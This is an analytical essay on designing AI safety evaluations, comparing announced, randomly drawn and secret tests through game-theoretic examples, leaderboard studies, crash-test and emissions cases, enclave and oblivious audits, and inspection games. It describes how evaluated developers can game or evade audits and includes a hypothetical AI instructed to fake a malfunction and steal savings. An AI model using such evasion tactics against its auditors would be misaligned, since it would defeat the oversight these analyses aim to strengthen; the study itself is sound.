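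Users type new questions into Chatbot Arena every day, so memorising old ones is of limited use, but a developer can still learn what kind of question to expect. The researchers trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data and measured their win rates on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same source. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. This shows what a developer could gain by training for the task, though not that any company did so.

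Some companies also had much more of this data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its competitors. This interest, which they disclose, is a reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

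The scoring rule affects how much of a known test a developer must prepare for. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculated the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top. It covered 22 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 57 subjects, and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the median across models.

| How the benchmark combines results | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
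|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 |
| Median score | 23 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 of 57 | 22 of 24 |

When a benchmark averages scores across subjects, a huge improvement in a few can make up for weakness in the rest. When it counts the share of rivals a model beats, winning a subject by a wide margin counts no more than winning it narrowly, so the developer has to improve in almost every subject. These results are calculated from score tables rather than observed cases of cheating. The calculations also favour the developer, because they assume that training on a dataset produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower the model's scores elsewhere.

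A safety evaluator can set a separate pass mark for each hazard instead of averaging the results, as in the two-hazard example. Good results on biology then can't make up for bad ones on hacking, but the developer still has no reason to work on a hazard that isn't tested.

The leaderboard findings apply best to tests of safeguards, because developers want a high score on both. A company that knows which attacks to expect can train its model against them, much as it can train for Arena-style questions. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a self-interested developer wants a low score, and training on the questions would raise it. Neither leaderboard study examined how a developer might lower a score.

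The rewards also differ, because every extra point on a leaderboard can help a company overtake a rival, while a developer has no reason to keep improving its score on a safety test with a pass mark once it is confident of passing. A developer also has fewer chances to experiment when the evaluator has one week and one version of a model than Meta had with 27 versions. The leaderboard studies are therefore good evidence that knowing a test in advance can be valuable, but weak evidence about whether developers neglect untested hazards.

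### Crash tests on one side of the car

Car safety has a closer parallel to the two-hazard example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, introduced a test in which the front corner of a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier overlaps only a quarter of the car's width and misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. Carmakers knew that IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, which it chose because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger.

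Four years later, IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with the top rating, Good, and crashed them on the passenger's side (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only one would have been rated Good on that side. Three would have been rated Acceptable, two Marginal and one Poor. In the worst, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS tests* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies this intrusion as the main reason for the difference between the two sides.

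The carmakers had made real improvements to the side that IIHS tested, and none of them had cheated. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant they could improve more models quickly. Some of the improvements were not visible from outside. The RAV4 and one other car looked lopsided once engineers removed the bumper covers, but two that looked symmetrical also performed much worse on the passenger's side.

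Seven cars are a small sample, and cars are never perfectly symmetrical. The steering wheel and pedals need supports, which may also strengthen the driver's side. But the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V both did well when IIHS gave them an older test on the passenger's side, with a barrier covering 40% of the car's width. IIHS's explanation is that carmakers sell these models around the world, and countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side. No other organisation ran the newer test, so carmakers had less reason to protect both sides against it.

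IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017. In April 2018, FenderBender (2018) reported that five of the seven small SUVs in a new round had earned a Good rating. This is what one would expect if carmakers respond to announced tests, although it was not a controlled comparison with the seven SUVs from 2016.

Car buyers often care about the person in the passenger seat, so carmakers have some reason to protect that side even without a crash test. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease are usually strangers to an AI developer's customers. The developer may therefore have less commercial reason than a carmaker to address a hazard that nobody tests.

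### The case for announcing tests

The crash tests are also some of the best evidence for announcing tests in advance. After IIHS introduced the driver-side test, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a Good rating. Ratings also improved on a separate side-impact test. When it began in 2003, only about one model in five was rated Good, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. Almost all later models were, and IIHS credits the improvement with saving lives. Carmakers need to know the standard years ahead because redesigning a car's body takes time. AI developers work faster, but they too need time to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or build better safeguards.

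An evaluator that announces its tests in advance can direct a whole industry's effort toward the hazards it considers worst. In the model from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, giving a capability more weight makes it more valuable for every developer to improve. Developers may still end up with different models, because each finds different capabilities easy to improve.

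When a gap appears in an announced test, the evaluator can extend the test, as IIHS did with the passenger's side, or raise the standard. The 20 small SUVs in the tougher side test had all earned Good ratings in the original version, but their results in the new one varied widely. Keeping the test private can also help, though not always. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models played some of the decision-makers. Moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

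Announcing a test also lets other people check it. Independent experts can point out that a biology test is too easy, or that an evaluator has forgotten an obvious route to a weapon. They can't do this if the evaluator keeps the test private, which was Liu's objection to the American standard for hacking ability. Truong and colleagues favour private tests but accept that such tests can reduce auditability and public accountability. Publishing the procedure while keeping the questions private would still allow much of this scrutiny, though outsiders couldn't check the questions.

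Public rules also treat developers alike. On Chatbot Arena, only some companies knew that private testing was possible. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends making every score permanent and publishing a limit on private versions, such as three at a time for each company. The White House's selective briefings create a similar inequality. If some companies will learn about a test anyway, announcing it publicly at least gives newcomers the same chance to prepare.

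Announcing tests achieves more when the evaluator can name and test for more of the danger. In the example with harms of 80 and 20, one announced test removes four-fifths of the harm. With ten equally serious hazards, one announced test would remove a tenth.

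## Tests drawn at random or kept secret

The evaluator in the two-hazard example can run only one test, but it doesn't have to tell the developer in advance which one. Suppose it announces that it will toss a fair coin after the developer hands over the model, and will test for hazard A on heads and hazard B on tails. A developer that covers one hazard now passes half the time. Its average return is 5, minus 3 for covering the hazard, which leaves 2. A developer that covers both hazards always passes and is left with 4. The developer therefore covers both, and the evaluator gets the same coverage from one test as it would from announcing two.

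### How even the draw must be

The coin doesn't have to be fair. Let *p* be the probability that the developer gives to test A. On average, covering only A earns 10p − 3, covering only B earns 10(1 − p) − 3, and covering both earns 4 whatever the draw. Covering both is better than covering only A if

4 > 10p − 3, which means p < 0.7,

and better than covering only B if

4 > 10(1 − p) − 3, which means p > 0.3.

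Covering both is also better than covering neither, which earns nothing. The developer therefore covers both hazards whenever *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. An evaluator that considers A the worse hazard could test for it 65% of the time, and the developer would still cover B.

This range arises because covering a hazard is worthwhile only if the chance of a test for it, multiplied by the value of the release, is more than the cost of covering it. If that cost is 3, the chance must be above 30% for a release worth 10, but only above 3% for a release worth 100.

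Because *p* is the developer's belief and may differ from the real odds, the evaluator has good reason to publish those odds. It needs to hide only the result of the draw, until the developer can no longer change the model. If the evaluator draws the test in January and the developer learns the result in February, with time left to change its safety work, the effect is the same as announcing the test.

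As long as tests are free, it is a Nash equilibrium for the evaluator to pick between the two tests with equal probability and for the developer to cover every hazard. Neither test would then find anything, so the evaluator gains nothing by changing the odds, and the developer would lose money by leaving a hazard uncovered.

### When safety work is expensive

Suppose each hazard costs 6 to cover instead of 3. Under an even draw, covering both hazards costs 12 for a release worth 10, a loss of 2. Covering one costs 6 for an average return of 5, a loss of 1. The developer does best to cover neither and give up the release. If the evaluator had announced test A, the developer would have covered A and earned 4.

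| Cost of covering each hazard | If the evaluator announces test A | If the evaluator announces an even draw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Developer covers A and earns 7 | Developer covers both and earns 4 |
| 6 | Developer covers A and earns 4 | Developer covers neither and earns 0 |

The same reversal happens at any cost between 5 and 10. An evaluator that counts only harm would still prefer the draw, because an unreleased model harms nobody, but the public loses a model that might have been useful. If the test is voluntary, the penalty for refusing it would also have to be more than 10 under the draw, compared with 6 for the announced test.

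Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, found that the best rules for school exams depend on the cost of learning, and compared the problem to policing speeding drivers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine is 200 for each watched mile a driver speeds on. If the police hide, a speeding driver risks an average fine of 20 per mile. A driver who gains 10 per mile from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, but one who gains 30 will speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, both drivers will obey the limit on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90, so announcing deters the second driver more than hiding does, but deters the first driver less.

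Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the exam requires, while students who learn easily should be given a vaguer description. By the same reasoning, an unannounced test works well for a large AI company whose safety work costs little compared with the value of a launch. A small company with little to gain from a release might do more safety work if it knew the test in advance.

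An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by publishing a shortlist of hazards and drawing the test from it. Suppose there are ten equally serious hazards, each costing 3 to cover, and the release is again worth 10. Covering a hazard is worthwhile only if its chance of being tested is at least 30%. An even draw over all ten gives each a 10% chance, so the developer covers none. If the evaluator announces the test, the developer covers only that hazard. With a shortlist of three, each has a one-in-three chance, and the developer covers all three and earns 1. With a fourth hazard on the list, the chance would fall to 25% and the developer would cover nothing. AISI similarly publishes its priorities but not its tests, though it also has other reasons for publishing the priorities.

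### Hidden scoring weights

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that people preparing for civil service exams would have to study every part of a subject if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this argument is right.

In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer wants a reasonable amount of both. One task is easier for the worker, but only the worker knows which. If the employer publishes a simple pay formula, the worker puts too much effort into the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published formula of the kind they study, or menu of such formulas, can make the worker put effort into both tasks whichever one is easier. The employer can instead write two formulas, each paying more for a different task, and promise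 to choose between them at random. A worker who dislikes risk will then spread effort across both tasks to insure against either choice.

A worker who dislikes risk wants higher pay for bearing the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues find that a published formula works better than hidden weights if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort across the tasks. Hidden weights work better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

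The developer in the two-hazard example covers both hazards even without any dislike of risk, because covering A doesn't make B more expensive to cover. In the model with the worker, effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, and something similar can happen to a developer. Suppose covering one hazard costs 3, but covering the second as well costs another 6 because the extra work delays the launch. Under an even draw, covering both now earns 1 for certain, while covering one earns either 7 or −3, an average of 2. A developer that cares only about the average covers just one hazard. A company that couldn't survive a blocked launch might still cover both. How well a random draw works can therefore depend on a developer's finances and its managers' tolerance for risk, which an evaluator may know little about.

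### Hazards that the evaluator has not thought of

The random tests described so far draw only from hazards the evaluator knows about. Truong and colleagues propose a four-step random test that may also get developers to work on tasks missing from the evaluator's list.

1. The evaluator announces that it will pick one task at random from those it can test, and that the model's performance on this task will be its whole score. It keeps the tasks private.
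2. The developer estimates how likely each task is to be among them.
3. The developer builds the model with the highest expected score, given those estimates.
4. The evaluator draws a task and publishes the score.

They call this the single-sample mechanism. It can work surprisingly well because the developer may overestimate what the evaluator knows. Suppose a company's researchers find that its model can help with a new kind of fraud. They might assume that the government institute has found this too, and so prepare for a test that nobody at the institute has thought of. If the institute published its list of tests, the researchers would know they didn't need to prepare for this one.

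Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much society loses when the developer's estimates are wrong:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π)

Here μ gives each task's importance to society, as shares that add up to 1, and π gives the developer's belief about how likely each task is to be drawn. B is the most that the choice of model can change performance on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that must move between tasks to turn one distribution into the other. If two tasks matter equally but the developer gives them chances of 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. With scores from 0 to 1, the loss is then at most 0.4. If the developer's beliefs match society's priorities exactly, there is no loss.

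In the proof, the developer has built the model that is best according to its own beliefs, so another model can be better for society only because society weighs some tasks differently. How much better it can be depends on how far apart the two sets of weights are and how much performance can vary on each task.

The limit is loose. Society can never lose more than B, so the formula adds no information once the distance reaches 0.25. (A more careful version of the same proof gives 2B instead of 4B.) Actual losses may be much smaller than the limit. Suppose the developer can build a specialist that scores 1 on task A and 0 on task B, or a generalist that scores 0.8 on both. If the developer puts 60% on task A and 40% on task B, the specialist's expected score is 0.6, so the developer builds the generalist and society loses nothing. If the developer were 90% sure of task A, it would build the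 specialist, and society would get an average score of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

The mechanism gives a developer no reason to work on a hazard that neither side has imagined, or one that the developer knows the evaluator is unaware of. Truong and colleagues think developers are often well informed, and cite OpenAI's investment in hard benchmarks as an example. That is reasonable for the largest companies, but a developer can know about a hazard without believing that an outsider will test for it.

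### How repeated tests reveal the policy

A developer that releases several models can learn from the earlier tests. Suppose the evaluator in the two-hazard example keeps its policy secret, and in fact always tests for A because its staff don't know how to test for B. At first, the developer has no idea which test to expect. One standard way to learn from experience is to begin as if one test of each kind had already happened, and then count. After *n* tests, all for A, the developer's probability for another test of A is

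(n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is 1/2 before the first release and 2/3 before the second. Both values are below 0.7, so the developer covers both hazards each time. Before the third release it is 3/4, so the developer stops covering B, and the evaluator's secret has lasted for two releases.

A developer initially more confident that the draw was even would take longer to drop B. If it started as though it had already seen ten tests of each kind, it would need to see 14 tests for A before dropping B.

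Truong and colleagues use the same counting rule in a more general result. Suppose there are N possible tasks, the developer knows them all, and its initial beliefs match society's priorities. After the developer has seen *m* tests, the loss is at most

4B · m / (m + N)

With 400 possible tasks, the fraction is about 0.02 after ten tests and 0.5 after 400. This is an upper limit on the damage, and the actual damage may be zero. If the evaluator draws tasks in proportion to their importance, a developer that learns the policy has no reason to neglect any of them. Leakage does harm when the evaluator's tests are narrower than the developer had expected.

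The evaluator can slow the leak by running fewer tests, but its results then become less reliable. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ, its average score on *k* randomly chosen tasks has a standard deviation of about σ divided by the square root of *k*, provided that *k* is small compared with the number of tasks available. If σ is 0.2, a one-task result typically misses the model's true average by about 0.2, which is far too imprecise to distinguish a model averaging 0.80 from one averaging 0.75. With 16 tasks, the typical error falls to 0.05. But if the developer finds out which tasks the evaluator used, it learns as much from a single 16-task round as it would from 16 one-task rounds.

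An evaluator could run many tests and reveal only whether the model passed. The developer would learn less about how the evaluator chooses tests, but it would have trouble fixing whatever went wrong. Since CAISI's agreements are meant to lead to voluntary improvements, its staff presumably have to tell companies something about what they found.

### Adding the missing tests

An evaluator can recover from a leak if it keeps changing what it tests. Suppose the evaluator that always tested for A learns how to test for B. Before each release, it moves a tenth of test A's probability to test B. The probability of test A falls to 0.9, then 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. After the fourth change it is below 0.7, so a developer that knows the current odds covers both hazards again. Leaks now help the evaluator, because it wants the developer to know that the policy has changed.

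The general version by Truong and colleagues works similarly. In each round, the evaluator discovers a task it has neglected, and it is more likely to find larger gaps. It then shifts a fixed share of its testing, called the correction rate, towards that task and others like it. The original bias shrinks by this share each round. Some error can persist because each correction targets one gap and may overshoot. The proof guarantees that this error vanishes only if the corrections are very broad and every task matters equally, so the paper's claim that incentives recover completely in the long run depends on those conditions.

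Finding the gaps is the hard part. Truong and colleagues suggest incident reports from users, regular reviews of test coverage, and checks on whether models' rankings change when the tests do. Waiting for incident reports is a poor way to discover a hazard that could kill many people. Even known gaps can take a long time to fill. HELM, a public set of language-model tests run at Stanford, grew by only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year.

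The paper's simulation uses the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. A statistical model explained the systems' right and wrong answers by eight underlying skills. The simulation used a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of them, and those covered four of the eight skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another.

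In a single round, when the evaluator published its list of tasks, the developer worked on the skills the evaluator knew, however many tasks the list contained. A private random draw came close to the best possible result for society if the developer knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss from leakage grew steadily, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then shrank. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely changed them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work today.

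The paper also derives a formula for the best number of tasks per round. The formula gives about 10 when the correction rate is 1% and 12 when it is 10%, but the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. The paper explains that at the 10% rate, a wide range of choices does almost equally well. Still, an evaluator would be unwise to rely on the formula for a precise number.

The simulation illustrates the theory using realistic relationships between tasks. It provides no evidence about how AI companies behave, because the simulated developer follows the decision rule that the theory assumes. It also covers academic knowledge, on which every developer wants a high score, rather than dangerous capabilities. The paper seems unfinished, since the June 2026 copy still contains template instructions that researchers are supposed to delete before submission. Its footer names the NeurIPS 2026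 conference, but its acceptance is unconfirmed.

### Secret tests that are not random

An evaluator can keep a developer uncertain by drawing tests at random or by keeping a fixed test secret. If it draws at random and publishes fair odds, it has to hide only the result of each draw, and only until the developer can no longer act on it, whereas a fixed test must stay secret for years.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure between 0 and 1 to an auditor 12 times. The auditor checks four of the reports, chosen at random. When the firm knew which four, it told the truth on those and added 0.05 to the rest, and the auditor never caught it. When the firm knew only that the auditor would choose four at random, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, whether the firm inflated every report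 or guessed which four would be checked and told the truth only on those. The guessing firm could escape only by getting all four right, a chance of 1 in 495.

The firm in this simulation follows a fixed plan and has no costs or rewards, so a real firm might behave differently. A firm that inflated a single report would escape detection two times out of three. But the auditor chose dates the same way in both versions, and the firm avoided detection in the first because it knew the result of the draw.

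A secret fixed test can also lose its value when one company gets to see it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in 2024 and kept largely private. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December of that year, when OpenAI announced a model with a record score. Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a holdout set. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

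Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But OpenAI could read much of FrontierMath, which was secret from most other developers. A company that has read the questions knows which kinds of mathematics to work on, even if it doesn't train on them. The holdout set offers some protection, because a model will arouse suspicion if it does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on the others.

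The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made better use of secrecy after the Volkswagen scandal. Carmakers knew the official laboratory test in detail, including the car's speed at each second, which helped Volkswagen's software recognise it. In September 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it would run additional tests under any conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal driving, but it refused to say what the tests would be.

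The official test remained, so carmakers still had a known standard to design for. The extra tests gave them a reason to keep cars as clean outside the laboratory as in it. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of fitting undisclosed emissions software to about 104,000 diesel vehicles, and said the expanded testing had revealed the vehicles' higher emissions. An AI evaluator could likewise publish a standard test for each hazard and add a few unannounced ones.

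### Keeping the questions secret

AI tests are harder to keep secret than car tests because the model usually runs on the developer's own computers, so an evaluator has to send every question to the company it is testing. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a computer can log every question, whereas a student who sits an exam remembers only some of them. A test may therefore stop being secret the first time an evaluator uses it.

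The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that they could still end up in later training data by accident. It proposes running the test in a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the operator can't look into. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions, and neither sees what the other sent. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

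This would suit the evaluator in the two-hazard example, who needs only a pass or a fail. A real evaluator would often want to read the model's answers, especially the strange ones, but would see only overall scores. Both sides must also trust the maker of the hardware. The method protects the questions but doesn't make their subject harder for the developer to guess.

An evaluator can also try to detect a leak after it happens. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) describes benchmarks that limit the score a model should reach without having seen the answer key. For example, an evaluator could write questions with two correct answers and secretly pick one of the two at random as the only answer that counts. A model that always finds a correct answer but hasn't seen the key would score about 50%. On a test of 100 questions, its chance of scoring 70 or more would be less than 1 in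 10,000, so a score that high would suggest that the key had leaked.

### Audits that the company cannot recognise

A company may also change its behaviour when it notices that it is being audited. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a search tool meant to help outsiders find fraudulent advertisements. Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators were using, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found. It could then make the regulators' results look better without paying to check advertisers systematically.

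Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide from a company which cases an auditor uses to test its model. In their main example, the auditor wants to know whether a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about people returns yes equally often for two groups. The auditor and the company agree on a large pool of cases, and the company supplies the model's decision on each one. The auditor then looks up the decisions for a smaller, secret selection of cases using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in a database without letting the owner see which ones. Another cryptographic technique can stop the company from changing the decisions once the audit has begun.

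A company that knows the exact test cases needs to falsify very few answers. In an audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of unfairness. The auditor can plant some cases whose true answers it already knows. If it plants 20 that the company can't spot, it has only about a 10% chance of catching the company if it falsifies two answers, but an 88% chance if it falsifies 40. A company that doesn't know which cases count has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes it more likely to get caught.

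Godinot and colleagues designed the method for a company that gives the auditor different answers from the ones its model produces. The developer in the two-hazard example falsifies nothing, so hiding which questions count would not make the developer cover hazard B if every question in the pool concerned hazard A. The company also sees the whole pool and could keep it to help prepare its next model.

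### How outsiders can check a secret test

A common objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes or favouritism. Companies that build private tests sometimes also sell services to the developers they rank, which gives outsiders another reason for suspicion.

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret and publishing the test's design. The questions on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, are secret until students sit it, but the College Board publishes what the exam is meant to measure and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST has long tested face-recognition software similarly, using sealed sets of images and publishing its procedures and results. Under the unpublished White House framework, by contrast, even the procedure is secret.

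Random draws are particularly easy to check. An evaluator can publish the odds in advance and a record of the draws afterwards. If it claimed to toss a fair coin and then tested for hazard A ten times in a row, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the claim, because a fair coin gives that result in only about one of every thousand sets of ten tosses. The evaluator could also hold the draw in front of witnesses after the developer has handed over the model.

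It is harder to check whether the hidden questions match the published design. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, private benchmarks gave more weight to some abilities and less to others than the public versions did. The researchers chose those differences by hand, and their choices determined which benchmarks became worse guides to what users wanted. People who see only the scores would have trouble noticing a mistake in the weighting.

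Publishing the questions after use would let anyone inspect them, but the evaluator would then need new ones, which can be expensive. According to Ishida and colleagues, one recent benchmark needed a Fields Medal winner and another needed more than 1,000 experts. For biology and weapons tests, even old questions may be too dangerous to publish. An evaluator could instead show them to a few independent specialists with security clearance, who would report publicly on the questions' quality without revealing their content.

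## Costly tests and the temptation to skip them

In the two-hazard example the test is free, so the evaluator never has a reason to skip it. Real tests cost money, and an evaluator that expects to find nothing wrong may prefer to spend that money elsewhere. A developer that expects no test may then spend less on safety.

### The inspection example

A second example, also with invented numbers, has only one hazard. Releasing the model is worth 10 to the developer, and safety work costs it 3. A test costs the evaluator 1 and always reveals whether the developer did the work. The evaluator blocks any unsafe model it tests. If it skips the test and the model is unsafe, the release harms the public, which the evaluator counts as a loss of 8. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

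| | Evaluator tests | Evaluator skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does the safety work | Developer 7, evaluator −1 | Developer 7, evaluator 0 |
| Developer skips the safety work | Developer 0, evaluator −1 | Developer 10, evaluator −8 |

No pair of fixed choices by the evaluator and the developer is stable. The evaluator won't run a costly test on a developer that always does the safety work, but the developer won't do the work if it expects no test.

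In equilibrium, both sides therefore have to randomise, and neither will do so unless its two options are equally good. Let *t* be the probability that the evaluator tests. The developer earns 7 if it does the safety work and 10(1 − t) on average if it doesn't. These are equal when

10(1 − t) = 7, which means t = 0.3.

Let *s* be the probability that the developer skips the work. The evaluator loses 1 if it tests and 8s on average if it doesn't. These are equal when

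8s = 1, which means s = 1/8.

An unsafe model is released when the developer skips the work and the evaluator skips the test. This happens with probability 1/8 × 0.7 = 0.0875, or about once in every 11 models. On average, the evaluator loses 0.3 from running tests and 0.7 from the harm, for a total of 1. It would lose the same amount by testing every model, so being able to skip tests does not reduce its average loss.

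### A promise to test

Suppose the evaluator can commit, before the developer acts, to testing a random 31% of models. A developer that skips the safety work then earns 6.9 on average, slightly less than the 7 it gets for doing the work. It therefore always does the work, no unsafe model is released, and the evaluator loses only an average of 0.31 from testing. Any testing rate above 30% has the same effect on the developer, so committing lets the evaluator cut its loss from 1 to about 0.3.

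The evaluator tests hardly any more models than before. It gains because the developer knows the evaluator won't cut back on testing when models become safer.

Such a promise is hard to keep. Once every developer does the safety work, every test costs 1 and finds nothing, so a manager with a tight budget could cancel this month's tests without causing harm this month. But developers that expected the cancellation would skip the safety work, and both sides would return to the equilibrium with one unsafe release in 11.

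### Fines for failing a test

A government might try to solve the problem with a fine. Suppose a developer that fails the test loses the release and also has to pay F. Skipping the safety work then earns 10(1 − t) − tF on average, which equals 7 when

t = 3 / (10 + F)

So the evaluator tests less as the fine rises. The developer still skips the work with probability 1/8, because this probability solves 8s = 1, which contains only the evaluator's losses. The table's three middle columns describe the equilibrium without commitment.

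| Fine | Models that the evaluator tests | Developers that skip the safety work | Unsafe models released | Evaluator's loss if it can commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 12.5% | 8.75% | about 0.3 |
| 20 | 10% | 12.5% | 11.25% | about 0.1 |
| 50 | 5% | 12.5% | about 11.9% | about 0.05 |

When the fine rises, developers at first skip less safety work. The evaluator then finds fewer unsafe models and tests less, until skipping the work is as attractive as it was before the increase. Slightly more unsafe models are released because the evaluator catches fewer of them. An evaluator that commits to a testing rate can instead use the larger fine to save money. With a fine of 20, it has to test only a little over 10% of models to deter every developer from skipping the work.

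In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) contrasted deciding whether to stay at home when it looks like rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be on patrol. Nobody's plans affect the weather, whereas the police can respond to how people drive. He called the mistake of treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) concluded that under a wide range of conditions a harsher penalty leaves crime unchanged in equilibrium and reduces policing.

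Tsebelis argued that, to reduce crime, a government has to change what the police gain and lose. In the inspection example, halving the cost of a test would halve the developer's violation rate to 1/16. If the evaluator instead counted an unsafe release as a loss of 80, the rate would fall to 1/80. This advice is open to dispute, since the title of Andreozzi (2004), *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, states the opposite result for the same kind of game.

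Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that Tsebelis's result fails if the policy-maker moves first, as the committed evaluator does here. Even when both sides choose at once, the result holds only if they choose between separate options, such as testing or not testing, rather than on a continuous scale, and only for fairly small changes in payoffs. In the inspection example, a liability rule could change payoffs enough that the result no longer holds. If the developer had to pay 4 for every unsafe model it released, it would earn at most 6 by skipping the safety work, so it would do the work even if nobody tested.

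Other replies question whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs using empirical findings and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the inspection game to one AI that solves problems and another that audits it, cites laboratory experiments with people. In those experiments, higher punishments reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

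Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced the calculating players with populations of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. Crime and inspection then rise and fall in cycles, and in a population of limited size, chance eventually leaves everyone making the same choice. Crime is more likely to die out when penalties are either high or only just above the gain from crime, and least likely when they are in between. When citizens vastly outnumber inspectors, the size of the penalty stops mattering.

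I don't expect these dynamics to describe a single national institute well, because it has no fellow inspectors to copy. That includes the case with rare inspectors, which might seem relevant because AI testing has very few evaluators.

 A more modest conclusion survives all of these replies: a regulator can't count on a fine to make up for a missing testing budget.

### Checking an AI before trusting its maker

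Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a customer who can pay to check an AI. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI does its job, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble might have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice and Bobble are the strategic players, while the AI only carries out its instructions, much like the model in the inspection example.

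Without a way to check, Alice expects theft and walks away. Suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI, Bobble, in a sealed environment and find out what it will do. She doesn't do this every time, because if Bobble were always honest, she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. In the equilibrium where she uses the check, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice pays for the check five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking.

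The numbers come from the same kind of equation as before. If Alice trusts Bobble without checking, she loses an average of $100,000 times the chance of theft, which equals the $7,000 fee when that chance is 7%. Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest and $150,000 by cheating a customer who doesn't check, so honesty and cheating pay equally well when one customer in six doesn't check. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Both would get nothing if she walked away.

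If the check cost only $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time, but Alice would still check five times out of six. A cheaper check makes Bobble more honest without making Alice check more often. There is still an equilibrium in which Alice expects theft and walks away, so offering a check does not guarantee trust.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a check that takes few enough resources can make both sides better off in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. But a check can also do harm. In another of their examples, one business partner could use a simulation to discover the other's password and steal the profits, so the other refuses to go into business. A developer might similarly worry about showing an evaluator its trade secrets.

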